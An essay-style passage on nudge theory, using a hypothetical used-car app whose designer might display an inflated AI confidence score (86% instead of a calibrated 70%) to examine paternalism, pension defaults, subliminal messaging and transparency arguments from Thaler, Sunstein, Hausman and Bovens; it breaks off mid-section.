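# Nudge theory and the deliberate adjustment of AI confidence displays

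## Nudges, AI confidence scores and the question they raise

Nudge theory is a body of work in behavioural economics and political philosophy on steering people's choices by changing how the options, or facts about them, are presented, while leaving every option open. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the theory its best-known form, and philosophers have disputed ever since which nudges are acceptable. AI systems that give advice have added a new case to that dispute, because many of them display a confidence score that designers can adjust.

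Suppose an app advises used-car buyers. The buyer enters the model, mileage and service history, forms a first opinion, and then reads the AI's prediction of whether the car will need a major repair within a year. For cars more than ten years old, the AI is right 70% of the time, and the app displays "70%" beside each prediction. Buyers are right less often on their own, but most of them decide that 70% isn't much and go with their hunch, so they end up with more bad cars than if they had followed the advice. The designer sees this in the records and considers displaying "86%" beside the same predictions. More buyers would then follow the advice and choose well, without knowing that the number had been changed.

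The app is imaginary, but Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made a similar change in an experiment. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, they inflated an AI's confidence using a formula that turns 70% into about 86% when both of its parameters equal 1.

### Choice architecture, nudges and paternalism

Choice architecture is the arrangement of options and information around a person who has to choose. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, call whoever creates that environment a choice architect, and they count features the chooser never notices as part of it. In the car app, the designer is the choice architect. She decides whether buyers give their own opinion before or after they see the prediction, how large the type is, and what number appears next to it. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, adds that every website has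 a design, so some choice architecture is inevitable. The same is true of the app, but that doesn't make 86% as good a starting point as 70%, because only one of those numbers matches the AI's record.

A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or changing their costs much. This is close to Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 definition, which the philosopher Gerald Dworkin quotes and discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. A tax on old cars is not a nudge because it changes costs, and an app that blocked the purchase of doubtful cars would not be one because it would remove options. Dworkin's list of things that Sunstein counts as nudges includes reminders, warnings, satellite navigation, default rules and even subliminal messages about healthy food, so calling something a nudge settles very little about whether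 anyone should do it. Sunstein separates educative nudges, such as warnings and labels, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment in a savings plan or the layout of a shop. A truthful "70%" is a label, so it is educative. The "86%" appears in the same place on the screen, but a buyer who reads it ends up knowing less about the AI than before, even if she buys a better car.

Libertarian paternalism is the policy of steering people toward what is better for them, as judged by themselves, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) call it libertarian because people may opt out of whatever arrangement the planner prefers, and paternalistic because they consider it legitimate for private and public institutions to try to influence people's choices in order to make them better off. They are concerned with decisions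 that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. The car buyers fit this description only in part, because the relevant information is already on the screen and they use it poorly.

Definitions of "better off" have varied. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) wanted it measured as objectively as possible, whereas Sunstein asks that nudges make people better off by their own judgment. For the car buyer the two standards mostly agree, since she and an outside observer would both count a car that runs as a success. They would conflict if the buyer, on learning about the 86%, said she preferred to see the true figure and make her own mistakes, because an objective count of good purchases doesn't include that preference.

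The older sense of paternalism is stricter. Dworkin's analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has three conditions: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because she believes it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote the other's good. He observes that Thaler and Sunstein's definition lacks the first condition. A warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with anyone, and he thinks "benevolence" could replace "paternalism" in their usage with no important loss.

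The shifted score is harder to classify than the cigarette packet. The buyers have not consented, and Dworkin intends that condition to cover people who are unaware of what someone is doing to them. The shift also meets the motive condition, as long as the designer cares only about the buyers. Whether it is paternalism then depends on whether it counts as interference. Dworkin's clear examples of interference include lying and withholding information that the person has a right to have, and a designer who replaces 70% with 86% certainly withholds the 70%. If buyers have a right to the true figure, the shift is paternalism in the full traditional sense. Whether they have that right is a moral question, as Dworkin notes about such cases, and a definition of paternalism cannot settle it.

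### Displayed confidence and calibration

Displayed confidence is the probability of being right that the AI shows the user for one answer. It is calibrated when it matches how often answers shown with that probability are right. For example, an AI might show "70%" beside each of 100 predictions about whether a car will break down within a year. If 70 of them come true, the score is calibrated at that level (a count of 68 or 73 would be ordinary luck). If the AI showed "86%" beside the same predictions, 70 would still come true, but a buyer who took the number at face value would expect 14 wrong predictions and get 30. The 86% is an example of adjusted confidence, which is displayed confidence that someone has changed on purpose because of how users will react to it.

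Calibration concerns groups of answers, so a score of 70% doesn't show which 30 of the 100 predictions are wrong. An AI that is right 70% of the time overall and displays 70% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. Raising every 70 to 86 doesn't help with this either, because the 30 wrong predictions get the same increase as the 70 right ones. If buyers gain from the shift, it is because the shift moves them toward advice that is, as a whole, better than their hunches.

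### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe people's behavior rather than their feelings about the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, points out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

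To observe reliance, researchers commonly ask for a first answer, then show the advice, then let the person revise. When there are two possible answers and the person's first answer differs from the advice, one of them must be right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes the four results that can follow:

| First answer | AI advice | The person keeps the first answer | The person switches |
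|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

When a person's first answer agrees with the AI's advice, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the person relied on the advice, since they might have given that answer anyway. The scheme also assumes that the AI gives one definite answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that most studies of this kind used systems that predict a single label, and the few on language models mostly asked for true-or-false judgments. The car app fits this assumption, but a chatbot's page of advice fits it much less well because the reader may take only half of it.

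The designer in the example assumes that under-reliance is the problem to solve. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, gives some support for this assumption. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice (under-reliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right (over-reliance). Both rates are small, and they are shares of different totals, so the ratio between them is not very meaningful. The rates also varied widely. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI confirmed a team's wrong first answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when the AIs agreed with each other on a wrong answer.

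In the same study, strong teams tended to rely on the AI too little and weak teams too much. Overconfidence is another source of under-reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which, among 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject recommendations they should have accepted. These differences are a problem for a shift that applies to everyone. Showing 86% may correct a buyer who overestimates her own eye for cars, but it also pushes a buyer who already follows the AI too readily to rely on it even more.

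Researchers hope for "appropriate reliance", which Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, the 86% achieves little even when it works. A buyer who accepts all 100 predictions rejects no correct advice but follows 30 wrong predictions. She may well do better overall than when she trusted her hunches, but she has become no better at spotting the 30 wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis would say that she is merely complying with the system. Steyvers and colleagues found something similar with explanations, in an experiment that *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites. Longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling the correct ones from the incorrect.

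Still, mere compliance seems to have some value. A person who buys one old car every eight years wants a sound car, and has little need to learn when the AI errs. If the AI's judgment is better than hers and she can't spot its mistakes, she does best by following it every time. But the definition does show that a higher success rate and better judgment are different benefits, and designers who claim to help users should say which one they mean and test the claim. Interventions had mixed results in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. They coded seven as having a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five as having a negative effect and six as having no explicit effect.

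### What a designer may change

A designer can change at least three things about a confidence score: its format, the number itself, and whether the user sees a number.

A change of format states the same fact in different words. The app might say that predictions like this one are wrong 30% of the time instead of right 70% of the time. Such rewording can strongly affect decisions. Sunstein and Thaler report that patients are far more likely to agree to a medical procedure when told that 90% of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead, and that the same framing affects doctors. But anyone who hears one version can work out the other by subtraction, so the designer has influenced the patient's choice without withholding any information.

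Changing the number itself, by contrast, replaces the true rate with a false one. A buyer who sees 86% cannot work back to the true 70% unless she knows how much somebody raised the figure.

The designer might also remove the score and show only the prediction. Buyers would lose a true figure without being given a false one. On Dworkin's account, that counts as interference only if they had a right to the figure, and it is hard to believe that users of every app have a right to a probability. Real designs can combine these changes. An app that replaces "70%" with "high confidence" changes the format and removes the number, and it may also mislead if most people take "high" to mean something like 90%.

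### The question

The difficult case is changing the number itself. May a designer shift the displayed confidence away from its calibrated value for the user's own benefit and without the user's knowledge?

The words "for the user's own benefit" exclude a company that inflates the score to sell subscriptions, but they also exclude many professional tools. If a radiologist follows an AI's advice more often and makes fewer mistakes, the benefit goes mainly to her patients. Sunstein and Thaler use a separate term, "libertarian benevolence", for using defaults and framing to help vulnerable third parties. The car buyer is a clearer example because she bears the consequences of her own errors. An argument that justifies deceiving the buyer for her own good would need further premises to justify deceiving a radiologist for the good of her patients.

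"Without the user's knowledge" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes noticing the feature, knowing that someone put it there for a purpose, and knowing how it works on people. The car buyer notices the 86% but does not know that anyone raised it, or why. Default rules seem to work about as well when people know about them. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default lost none of its effect when people learned that it had been chosen deliberately. Disclosure would probably weaken an adjusted confidence score more, because a buyer who learns that "86%" appears beside predictions that come true 70% of the time can read 86 as 70. If so, the adjustment works only while it stays hidden, which leaves it open to the objection from some philosophers that some nudges bypass a person's reason.

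Whether the shift is a lie is a separate question from whether it wrongs users. A designer could wrong users without lying to them, and some philosophers hold that a lie told for someone's good can be justified.

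## The cafeteria line and the pension default: the case for nudging

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging mainly through two examples, a cafeteria and a company pension. In both, someone has to choose an arrangement, and it can work without anyone saying anything false.

### The cafeteria line

Suppose the director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. In their 2003 article, Thaler and Sunstein consider three options. She could choose the order she thinks will make customers best off, choose at random, or maliciously try to make customers as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein accept that the first option is paternalistic, and ask whether anyone would recommend the other two.

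She might instead try to give customers whatever they would have chosen anyway. But if they take cake or fruit depending on which comes first, they have no independent choice for her to copy. Thaler and Sunstein call this a problem of circularity. The problem disappears when most customers would choose the same food in any order, and Thaler and Sunstein think she can then usually follow the majority.

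Thaler and Sunstein also consider a stronger version, in which the desserts are in a different place from the rest of the food and diners have to get up after the meal to fetch one. On a standard economic analysis, this makes dessert-eaters worse off and nobody better off. They reply that diners who would eat a dessert in front of them, but could resist with a little help, would prefer this arrangement. They accept it as long as the desserts are easy to find and the director forbids nothing.

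### The pension default

Data support the pension example. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement savings plan that employees pay into from their wages, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Under the usual opt-in design, a new employee receives some information and a form, and joins only if she returns the form. Under automatic enrolment, she receives the same information and has the same options, but she joins unless she opts out.

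Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after a change to automatic enrolment. Initial participation was 49% before the change and 86% after it. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001), in *For Better or For Worse*, used several years of records from three other large employers' plans and also found that few employees opted out. Madrian and Shea's comparison somewhat exaggerates the lasting difference, because most employees at firms with a matching contribution join eventually, and automatic enrolment mostly makes them join much sooner.

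Madrian and Shea found that, as a side effect, many participants hired under automatic enrolment kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination few employees hired earlier had picked. Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* explains that many who kept these defaults missed part of the employer's matching money as a result.

Suppose an employee earns $40,000 and her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar she saves, on savings of up to 6% of her pay. If the default rate is 3%, she saves $1,200 a year and receives $600. At 6%, she would save $2,400 and receive $1,200. An employee who would never have joined gains $600 a year in matching money, but one who would have joined at 6% and now stays at 3% loses $600 a year.

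Madrian and Shea attribute the behaviour partly to inertia and partly to employees' treating the default as investment advice. Thaler and Sunstein give similar explanations and say that, for their purposes, the choice between them doesn't much matter. It does matter for the side effect, because an employee who takes 3% as her employer's recommendation, unlike one who never gets round to the form, has made a judgement about the rate, and a bad one if the employer chose it for some other reason.

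A better default can fix some of this. Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi designed a plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree in advance to raise their contributions with every pay rise. At the first company to use it, those who joined raised their savings from 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years. But they had volunteered, so the figures don't show what the plan would do for people who didn't want to save more.

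### The premises of the defence

The case for nudging in these examples has five premises:

1. Some arrangement is unavoidable, and any arrangement will influence people.
2. People make predictable mistakes, so their unaided choices are not always best for them.
3. Opting out stays cheap.
4. The standard of success is the chooser's own judgement of what makes her better off.
5. The architect must be willing to defend the nudge publicly.

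The claim that nudging is unavoidable is hard to dispute in the cafeteria, where the food has to go somewhere. It also holds for the pension, because leaving people out until they return a form is also a default. An employer could require every new employee to tick "yes" or "no", but Thaler and Sunstein regard this as another arrangement with its own effects. It produces more enrolment than opt-in and less than automatic enrolment, and it makes people decide when they would rather not.

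However, their conclusion that paternalism is unavoidable is too strong. Paternalism in their sense aims to make people better off, but they show only that affecting people's choices is unavoidable. A director who arranges the food at random affects what her customers eat without trying to improve their lives. So they can use the premise to answer the complaint that she influences people at all, but not to settle what she should try to achieve.

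Thaler and Sunstein draw on decades of psychological research to argue that people make predictable mistakes. They call the perfectly rational chooser of economics textbooks an Econ, and real people Humans. An Econ's forecasts can be wrong but aren't biased, while Humans' forecasts often err consistently in one direction.

One of their examples is a study by Benartzi and Thaler of employees who had chosen their own pension investments. The researchers showed each employee the likely retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios: her own, the average of her colleagues' choices and the median of those choices. Only 20% preferred their own to the median. Because the employees judged the portfolios themselves, this is good evidence that they gained little from choosing for themselves. It doesn't show that their employer would have chosen better, since the portfolio they liked came from their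 colleagues' choices. Another example, that 61% of Americans were overweight or obese, is less convincing, because some people knowingly accept a risk to their health for food they enjoy.

An easy way to opt out protects people whom the choice architect has misjudged. Sunstein allows that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, since they may know best how to live their own lives. For example, a saver with urgent debts can leave the pension plan, and a diner who wants cake can still choose it over the fruit.

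But a default works largely because people don't bother to change it, so they may not opt out even when doing so is easy. This undermines one method Thaler and Sunstein recommend for choosing a default, which is to pick the one that the fewest people opt out of. They infer from the small number of opt-outs that employees are satisfied enough with automatic enrolment. By the same reasoning, employees who stayed at the default contribution rate would have been satisfied with that too, although few of their predecessors had chosen it. A low opt-out rate is some evidence that nobody is desperate to leave, but little evidence that employees are satisfied.

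The requirement of public defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose publicity principle Thaler and Sunstein adopt in *Nudge*. The principle forbids a government to select a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Thaler and Sunstein support it partly because a government that hides its reasons risks embarrassment if those reasons come out, but they consider respect for the people it governs more important.

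Both standard cases pass this test easily. The cafeteria director could put up a sign explaining why the fruit comes first, and the employer already tells new staff that they will join the plan unless they opt out. But the principle only requires them to be willing to defend the policy, not to tell each person about the nudge as it happens, so a director who put up no sign could still satisfy it.

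*Do People Like Nudges?* (Sunstein, 2015) reports widespread support for the kinds of nudges that democratic governments have used, based partly on a nationally representative American survey. Sunstein also says that such evidence cannot resolve the ethical questions. That seems right, because a majority can approve of a default that treats a minority badly.

### Asymmetric paternalism

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues proposed a related test, asymmetric paternalism, in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). A policy passes if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who don't. The test suits readers who distrust paternalism, because they don't have to believe that most people choose badly. A rule that barely burdens careful choosers can be worthwhile even if only a few others need it.

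The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the share of people who would make the mistake, B the benefit to each of them, and C the cost to each of the others. Leaving aside the cost of running the policy, it does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Take 100 new employees on the terms of the earlier example. Suppose that 30 of them want to join the pension plan but would never return the form, and that automatic enrolment brings each of them $600 a year in matching money. The other 70 spend ten minutes checking or changing their enrolment, which costs each of them $10. The benefit is $18,000 and the cost is $700, so the policy passes comfortably. (This counts only the employer's money and the time, and ignores what people might have done with the wages they saved.)

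Suppose that 20 of those 70 would have joined at 6% under the old design but now stay at the 3% default. Each loses $600 in matching money, for a total of $12,000. The other 50 still spend $10 worth of time each, so the total cost is $12,500 and the net benefit falls from $17,300 to $5,500. If 30 people stayed at the default in this way, there would be no net benefit.

These numbers are invented, but the same problem appears in Madrian and Shea's data. The test treats those who err and those who don't as two fixed groups, although a default can lead people into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. An employer who wants to pass the test has to count these people too, and would probably do better with a 6% default.

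### Better off "as judged by themselves"

All of this assumes that we can tell whether a person is better off. *Nudge* uses the judgement of the people nudged as the standard. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) defends that standard against the economist Robert Sugden by separating cases according to what people wanted before the nudge.

In many cases, the people being nudged already have a clear preference. Edna, a professor in one of Sunstein's examples, thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got round to it. When the university introduces automatic enrolment, she stays in and is very glad. Sunstein compares such nudges to satellite navigation, which may offer a better route than the driver would find herself but lets her choose the destination.

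Other people have trouble with self-control. Ted, for example, smokes, wishes he had never started and cannot stop. When the government requires graphic images of disease on cigarette packets, he quits and is glad he did. Sugden agrees that the standard works for people like Ted, but he doubts that many people would admit to such a problem.

Sunstein asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they had a self-control issue. He found that 70% agreed and 22% disagreed, though he calls the test preliminary. The question began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which may have encouraged agreement. People can also admit that they eat too much cake without wanting their employer to move it.

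The hardest cases are those in which the nudge creates the preference. Mary, for example, would prefer whichever health plan she was enrolled in by default, whether it was cheap with limited coverage or expensive with broad coverage. She would judge herself better off either way, so the architect cannot use her judgement to choose the default. Sunstein accepts this and suggests that architects investigate people's welfare directly, or find out what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. The standard still rules out any plan Mary would dislike once enrolled.

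This reply is reasonable, but the categories apply to people rather than policies. Edna and someone like Mary could work at the same university and have the same pension default. The university usually can't tell them apart. A survey showing that both are content a year later wouldn't help, because the university would need to know what each wanted before it enrolled them.

### Hausman's objection to purified preferences

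The philosopher Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that some nudges bypass people's reasoning. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), Hausman makes a different objection, to the standard itself. He supports many of the same nudges as Thaler and Sunstein but thinks the two justify them in the wrong way.

He begins with an easy sort of mistake. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. Her choice was a mistake by her own preferences, because she would not have drunk the wine had she known. This kind of mistake is the most relevant to an AI's confidence score if users misjudge how often the AI is right.

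A friend of Hausman's who is close to being diabetic has a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party, knowing what is in it and what it may do to her. The next morning she regrets it. Economists normally assume that people choose what they prefer, given their beliefs, and on that view she preferred the mousse at the time. To call her choice a mistake, they need another set of preferences that it violates.

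The usual candidate is her "purified" preferences, those she would have had without the flaws in her reasoning. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden had already criticised this idea. They described it as a model in which each person is an Econ trapped inside a faulty psychological shell and the economist's job is to work out what the Econ wants.

Hausman's main objection is that behavioural economics gives reason to doubt that the inner Econ exists. Much of the research suggests that people construct preferences when they have to choose, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have, and that the setting affects what they construct. If so, there may be no underlying preferences to purify, and an economist who says what the mousse-eater "really" prefers may be inventing a ranking.

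He accepts that some employees have settled views about retirement saving, and that the default doesn't affect whether they enrol. But he thinks automatic enrolment has such a large effect because many others have no settled view and form one around whatever the employer has arranged. They may then be equally content in the plan or out of it.

Hausman would therefore judge nudges by prudential rules of thumb, which are rough generalisations about what is good for most people. For the cafeteria he needs only three: fruit is healthier than mousse, health is good, and mousse has no generally important advantage over fruit. The director doesn't need to know whether fruit is better for a particular customer, because a customer who wants the mousse can take it. Hausman thinks such generalisations are a doubtful basis for coercion but sufficient for a nudge.

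He anticipates the complaint that these rules avoid every hard question about what well-being is. He admits they are unsatisfactory as philosophy, but argues that a cafeteria manager can act without a theory of well-being. He also assumes that whoever applies the nudge has the authority to promote benefits that almost nobody disputes, but grants that others may contest this assumption.

The objection succeeds against the standard in cases like Mary's, and Sunstein comes close to accepting it in his reply. He writes that the guiding aim is welfare and that people's judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. Hausman takes this to mean that people's approval is only evidence of welfare. The original standard still works for people like Edna, though, and a choice architect has no reason to replace their stated goals with a rule of thumb.

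Hausman's alternative is easier to apply, but it moves the final judgement from the chooser to the architect. That seems harmless when the rule is about fruit. The rule that Americans save too little is easier to dispute, because it depends on how people should weigh present needs against later ones. It is also too general to determine whether a pension default should be 3% or 6%.

### How large the effects are

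Hausman argues, in part, that nudges are low-risk because they are weak and people remain free to ignore them. Sunstein, answering critics who consider nudges trivial, says that some have "quite large impacts". Both can be true because the effects of nudges vary greatly.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, that puts the average nudged person at about the 67th percentile of people without the nudge. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger effects than changes to the information people received, and the effects on food choices were especially large.

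But researchers and journals are more likely to publish a trial that worked than one that failed, so an average of published results tends to be too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and estimated an average effect of only 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. An effect that size would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The correction depends on a statistical model of which results are missing, and nobody can observe those directly.

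*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided much of this difficulty by including every trial, published or not, that had been run by two large American nudge units, which are teams that design and test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and raised the target behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples in the academic trials.

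This is the best evidence of the three on what an ordinary government nudge achieves, and it shows a small effect. A 1.4-point gain can still be worth having when it comes from rewording a letter that an agency was going to send anyway. We can't infer much from any of these averages about automatic enrolment, which raised initial participation by 37 points in Madrian and Shea's data. Hausman's reassurance that nudges are weak doesn't apply to a default that strong, so the employer has more reason to check who loses by it and to get the contribution rate right.

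## The subliminal toothbrushing message: the objection that nudges bypass reason

Suppose a government wants people to brush their teeth more often. It requires television stations to flash the words "Brush your teeth!" during evening programmes, too briefly for viewers to notice, and people start brushing more. The government has not banned anything or made anything more expensive, and people can still choose not to brush. On Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 definition, the message seems to count as a nudge.

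Hausman and Welch invented this case for their 2010 article *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*. They compare it with a law that punishes drivers who don't wear seat belts, which they support although it limits liberty. They think the hidden message may threaten liberty more than the law does, if liberty includes people's control over their own thinking. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their argument at length because he finds that many people feel uneasy about government nudges but struggle to say why.

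Hausman and Welch assume for the sake of argument that subliminal messages work, and ask what would be wrong with an effective one.

### Freedom and autonomy

The argument has six steps:

1. A person's freedom, in the narrow sense, depends on which options are open to her.
2. Her autonomy is the control she has over her own evaluation and deliberation.
3. Rational persuasion, which is influence by facts and arguments she can assess, leaves her in control of both.
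4. Other kinds of influence can change what she chooses without going through her own assessment of the options.
5. An influence of that sort can therefore leave her freedom intact and still reduce her autonomy.
6. Some nudges, including defaults, work in that way, so it is no answer to say that people remain free to choose otherwise.

The seat-belt law makes a driver's options worse but leaves her to weigh them herself. If she hates seat belts, she knows about the law, weighs the fine against the discomfort and buckles up. The viewer who reaches for his toothbrush has all his old options, but he is acting partly on a message he never noticed, so he can't decide how much weight to give it.

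Hausman and Welch also worry that the method is "so open to abuse". Viewers can't object to a message they don't know about, whereas the driver can complain about the law or vote against the politicians who passed it. The government could also use the same method to send other messages.

The risk of abuse and the loss of control are separate reasons. If honest inspectors approved every message, abuse would be less likely, but the viewer would have no more control than before. The loss of control seems small here, since few people deliberate about brushing their teeth, whereas a fine can be a real burden to a driver with little money. It is therefore hard to accept that this one message is worse than the law, though the claim is more plausible for a general practice of hidden messages. Gingerich (2015) quotes a more cautious version from the same article, in which attempts to undermine people's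 control over their deliberation are "prima facie" as threatening to liberty as open coercion, meaning before any arguments in their favor are considered.

A critic might reply that nobody persuades by reason alone. A doctor who gives a patient good arguments for an operation may persuade him because of her smile or her air of authority. Hausman and Welch accept this, but they answer that someone who offers facts and valid arguments still has a very different aim from someone who tries to exploit inattention.

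That answer is about the influencer's aim, whereas the six steps are about what happens to the person being influenced. A patient who gives in to a warm smile may have no more control over her decision than an employee who stays with a default. The difference in aim may be a reason to think better of the doctor than of the employer, but it doesn't show that the employee has lost more autonomy than the patient.

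Step 6 is also open to dispute, because some philosophers hold that many nudges work by giving people reasons. If an employee stays in the pension plan because she takes the default as advice, she has made an assessment, though perhaps a poor one.

### Three distinctions

Hausman and Welch don't conclude that every nudge is wrong. They draw three distinctions to separate the troubling ones from the rest.

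One distinction is between avoidable and unavoidable shaping of people's choices. The effect of food order in a cafeteria is unavoidable. Hausman and Welch say that unavoidable shaping must be permissible, and that the customer's choice is arguably no less her own than it would have been anyway.

Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, gives this less weight. He argues that even if some influence is unavoidable, nobody has to arrange options to steer people toward a particular one. The cafeteria director could, for example, order the food by lottery. But the order would affect her customers just as much, and they would be no better able to resist it. The lottery would only remove her judgement from the arrangement, and probably few of them would accept a worse diet for that.

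Another distinction is between pushing people toward an option and counteracting a weakness in how they decide. A cooling-off period gives a buyer a few days to cancel a purchase she made in excitement. Mandated choice makes each new employee tick "yes" or "no" to the pension plan. In Collins's extracts, Hausman and Welch say that such measures seem to improve a person's ability to choose rationally. They still affect results, since a cooling-off period can only reduce completed sales. So the distinction has to depend on what the architect intends and on whether people end up thinking more.

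The last distinction is between shaping that makes people's decisions more distorted and shaping that leaves them about as distorted as before. Without the television message, some viewers would neglect their teeth out of laziness or forgetfulness, but Hausman and Welch think the message would threaten people's ability to choose well more than those failings do. In the cafeteria, by contrast, the position of the food would have influenced some customers anyway.

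Automatic enrolment in a pension does both. Inertia would have kept some employees out of the plan, and the new default uses the same inertia to keep them in, so their decisions are no more distorted than before. But an employee who would have chosen to save 6% of her pay and now stays at the 3% default makes a worse decision because of the new design. Applying the distinction therefore requires some idea of what each group would have done without the policy.

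None of this fully answers the objection. Hausman and Welch maintain that deliberately shaping a choice still imposes one person's will on another, even when accident would have influenced the choice just as strongly. Hausman later gives the example of Marilyn, an employer who arranges matters so that her employees pick exactly the pension plans she thinks best for them. He says that when she congratulates herself, she is celebrating her power over them.

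### Hausman's second thoughts

In 2010 Hausman and Welch called organised efforts to shape people's choices a form of "disrespectful social control". By 2018 Hausman was less worried about nudges. He says the charge of disrespect doesn't strike him as deeply disturbing. We put handrails on stairs because people fall, and he sees nothing insulting in setting a default because people put things off, as long as the government doesn't single out one group as especially foolish.

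He still thinks the threat to autonomy is serious in principle. He compares two employers. One trains employees to evaluate pension options and then requires them to choose, while the other sets defaults so that they save what she considers prudent. The second employer is trying to control what they choose, however kindly she means it. But he suspects that nudges are too weak to do autonomy much harm. As evidence, he cites a trial by Kevin Volpp and colleagues that combined several methods but failed to get patients to take their medication more reliably.

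The trial doesn't support him very well. Its methods included financial incentives, which aren't nudges, and the failure of one medication programme is weak evidence about pension defaults. And Hausman and Welch assume that their imaginary message has a strong effect.

His list of eleven ways to influence people without coercing them or giving them significant material incentives is more useful. It includes informing, educating, deceiving and confusing. He reserves "nudging" for changing the circumstances of a choice in order to neutralise or exploit weaknesses in people's deliberation. He classes subliminal images as brainwashing, together with drugs and hypnotism, and thinks governments should not use brainwashing, confusion or deception to improve people's choices. The toothbrushing message is therefore not a nudge in this scheme. It shows that an influence can leave every option open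 and still be seriously wrong, but it doesn't show that a pension default is wrong. Employees can find out that a default is there, which is at least one important difference from a subliminal message.

### Bovens on transparency

The philosopher Luc Bovens builds his account on that difference. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) contrasts the cafeteria with an imaginary government campaign to improve the diet of a particular social group. The government picks a television programme popular with the group and inserts images of people happily eating carrots, each shown too briefly to see. Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal images like these, and would do so even if the government announced them beforehand. The publicity principle can't explain their view, because a government that announces the images is defending its policy in public.

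According to Bovens, a government can be open about its methods in general without being open about each use of them. It could announce that it uses both cafeteria layouts and hidden images. A customer in the cafeteria can then see that the fruit comes first and the cake last, but a viewer still can't see the carrots in a hidden image.

Bovens requires only that a watchful person could, in principle, detect each nudge and its purpose. He doesn't demand a sign beside the fruit, because he thinks nudges tend to work best when people aren't thinking about them. He gives the example of car buyers who add an expensive radio on the day they buy the car, but would never consider buying it at the same price a day later. Once someone points this out, they typically try to be more consistent. A sign in the cafeteria could have a similar effect.

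Experts with special equipment could presumably detect the hidden images too. Bovens thinks this isn't enough, because people want to be able to check for themselves. He is particularly concerned with people who never wanted the government to nudge them. Even if a majority voted for nudges, this minority should be able to recognise each one and avoid it.

Bovens's test gives sensible results for the carrots and the cafeteria, but it isn't clear how watchful a person has to be. A customer can see where the fruit is without knowing that its position affects what people take, or that someone put it there for that reason. She may need some psychology to work this out. A suspicious viewer could now find the subliminal message by recording the programme on a phone and going through it frame by frame. The test needs a standard of ordinary attention, or it will allow almost any influence that can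 be detected.

Besides transparency, Bovens considers whether a nudge brings a person's actions into line with her overall preferences, and he is less troubled by one that does. Moving the fruit forward in a cafeteria helps someone who wants to eat healthily but keeps taking ice cream. But a glutton who values rich food acts against his own view of a good life if he absent-mindedly takes an apple.

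He also suggests that repeated nudging may make people worse at looking after themselves, much as a teacher who shouts for silence may have to shout louder every week. Bovens says this is an empirical question that is hard to test. Hausman finds only a little evidence for the effect. He sympathizes with the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who would rather someone helped him become a better chooser than took advantage of his thoughtlessness, even for his own good. But Hausman replies that a nudge may still be better than nothing if training doesn't work.

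### Hansen and Jespersen's grid

In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Hansen and Jespersen (2013) think Bovens exaggerates the conflict between openness and effectiveness. London streets, for example, have "look right" painted on them for pedestrians who expect traffic from the other side, and the words work because people notice them.

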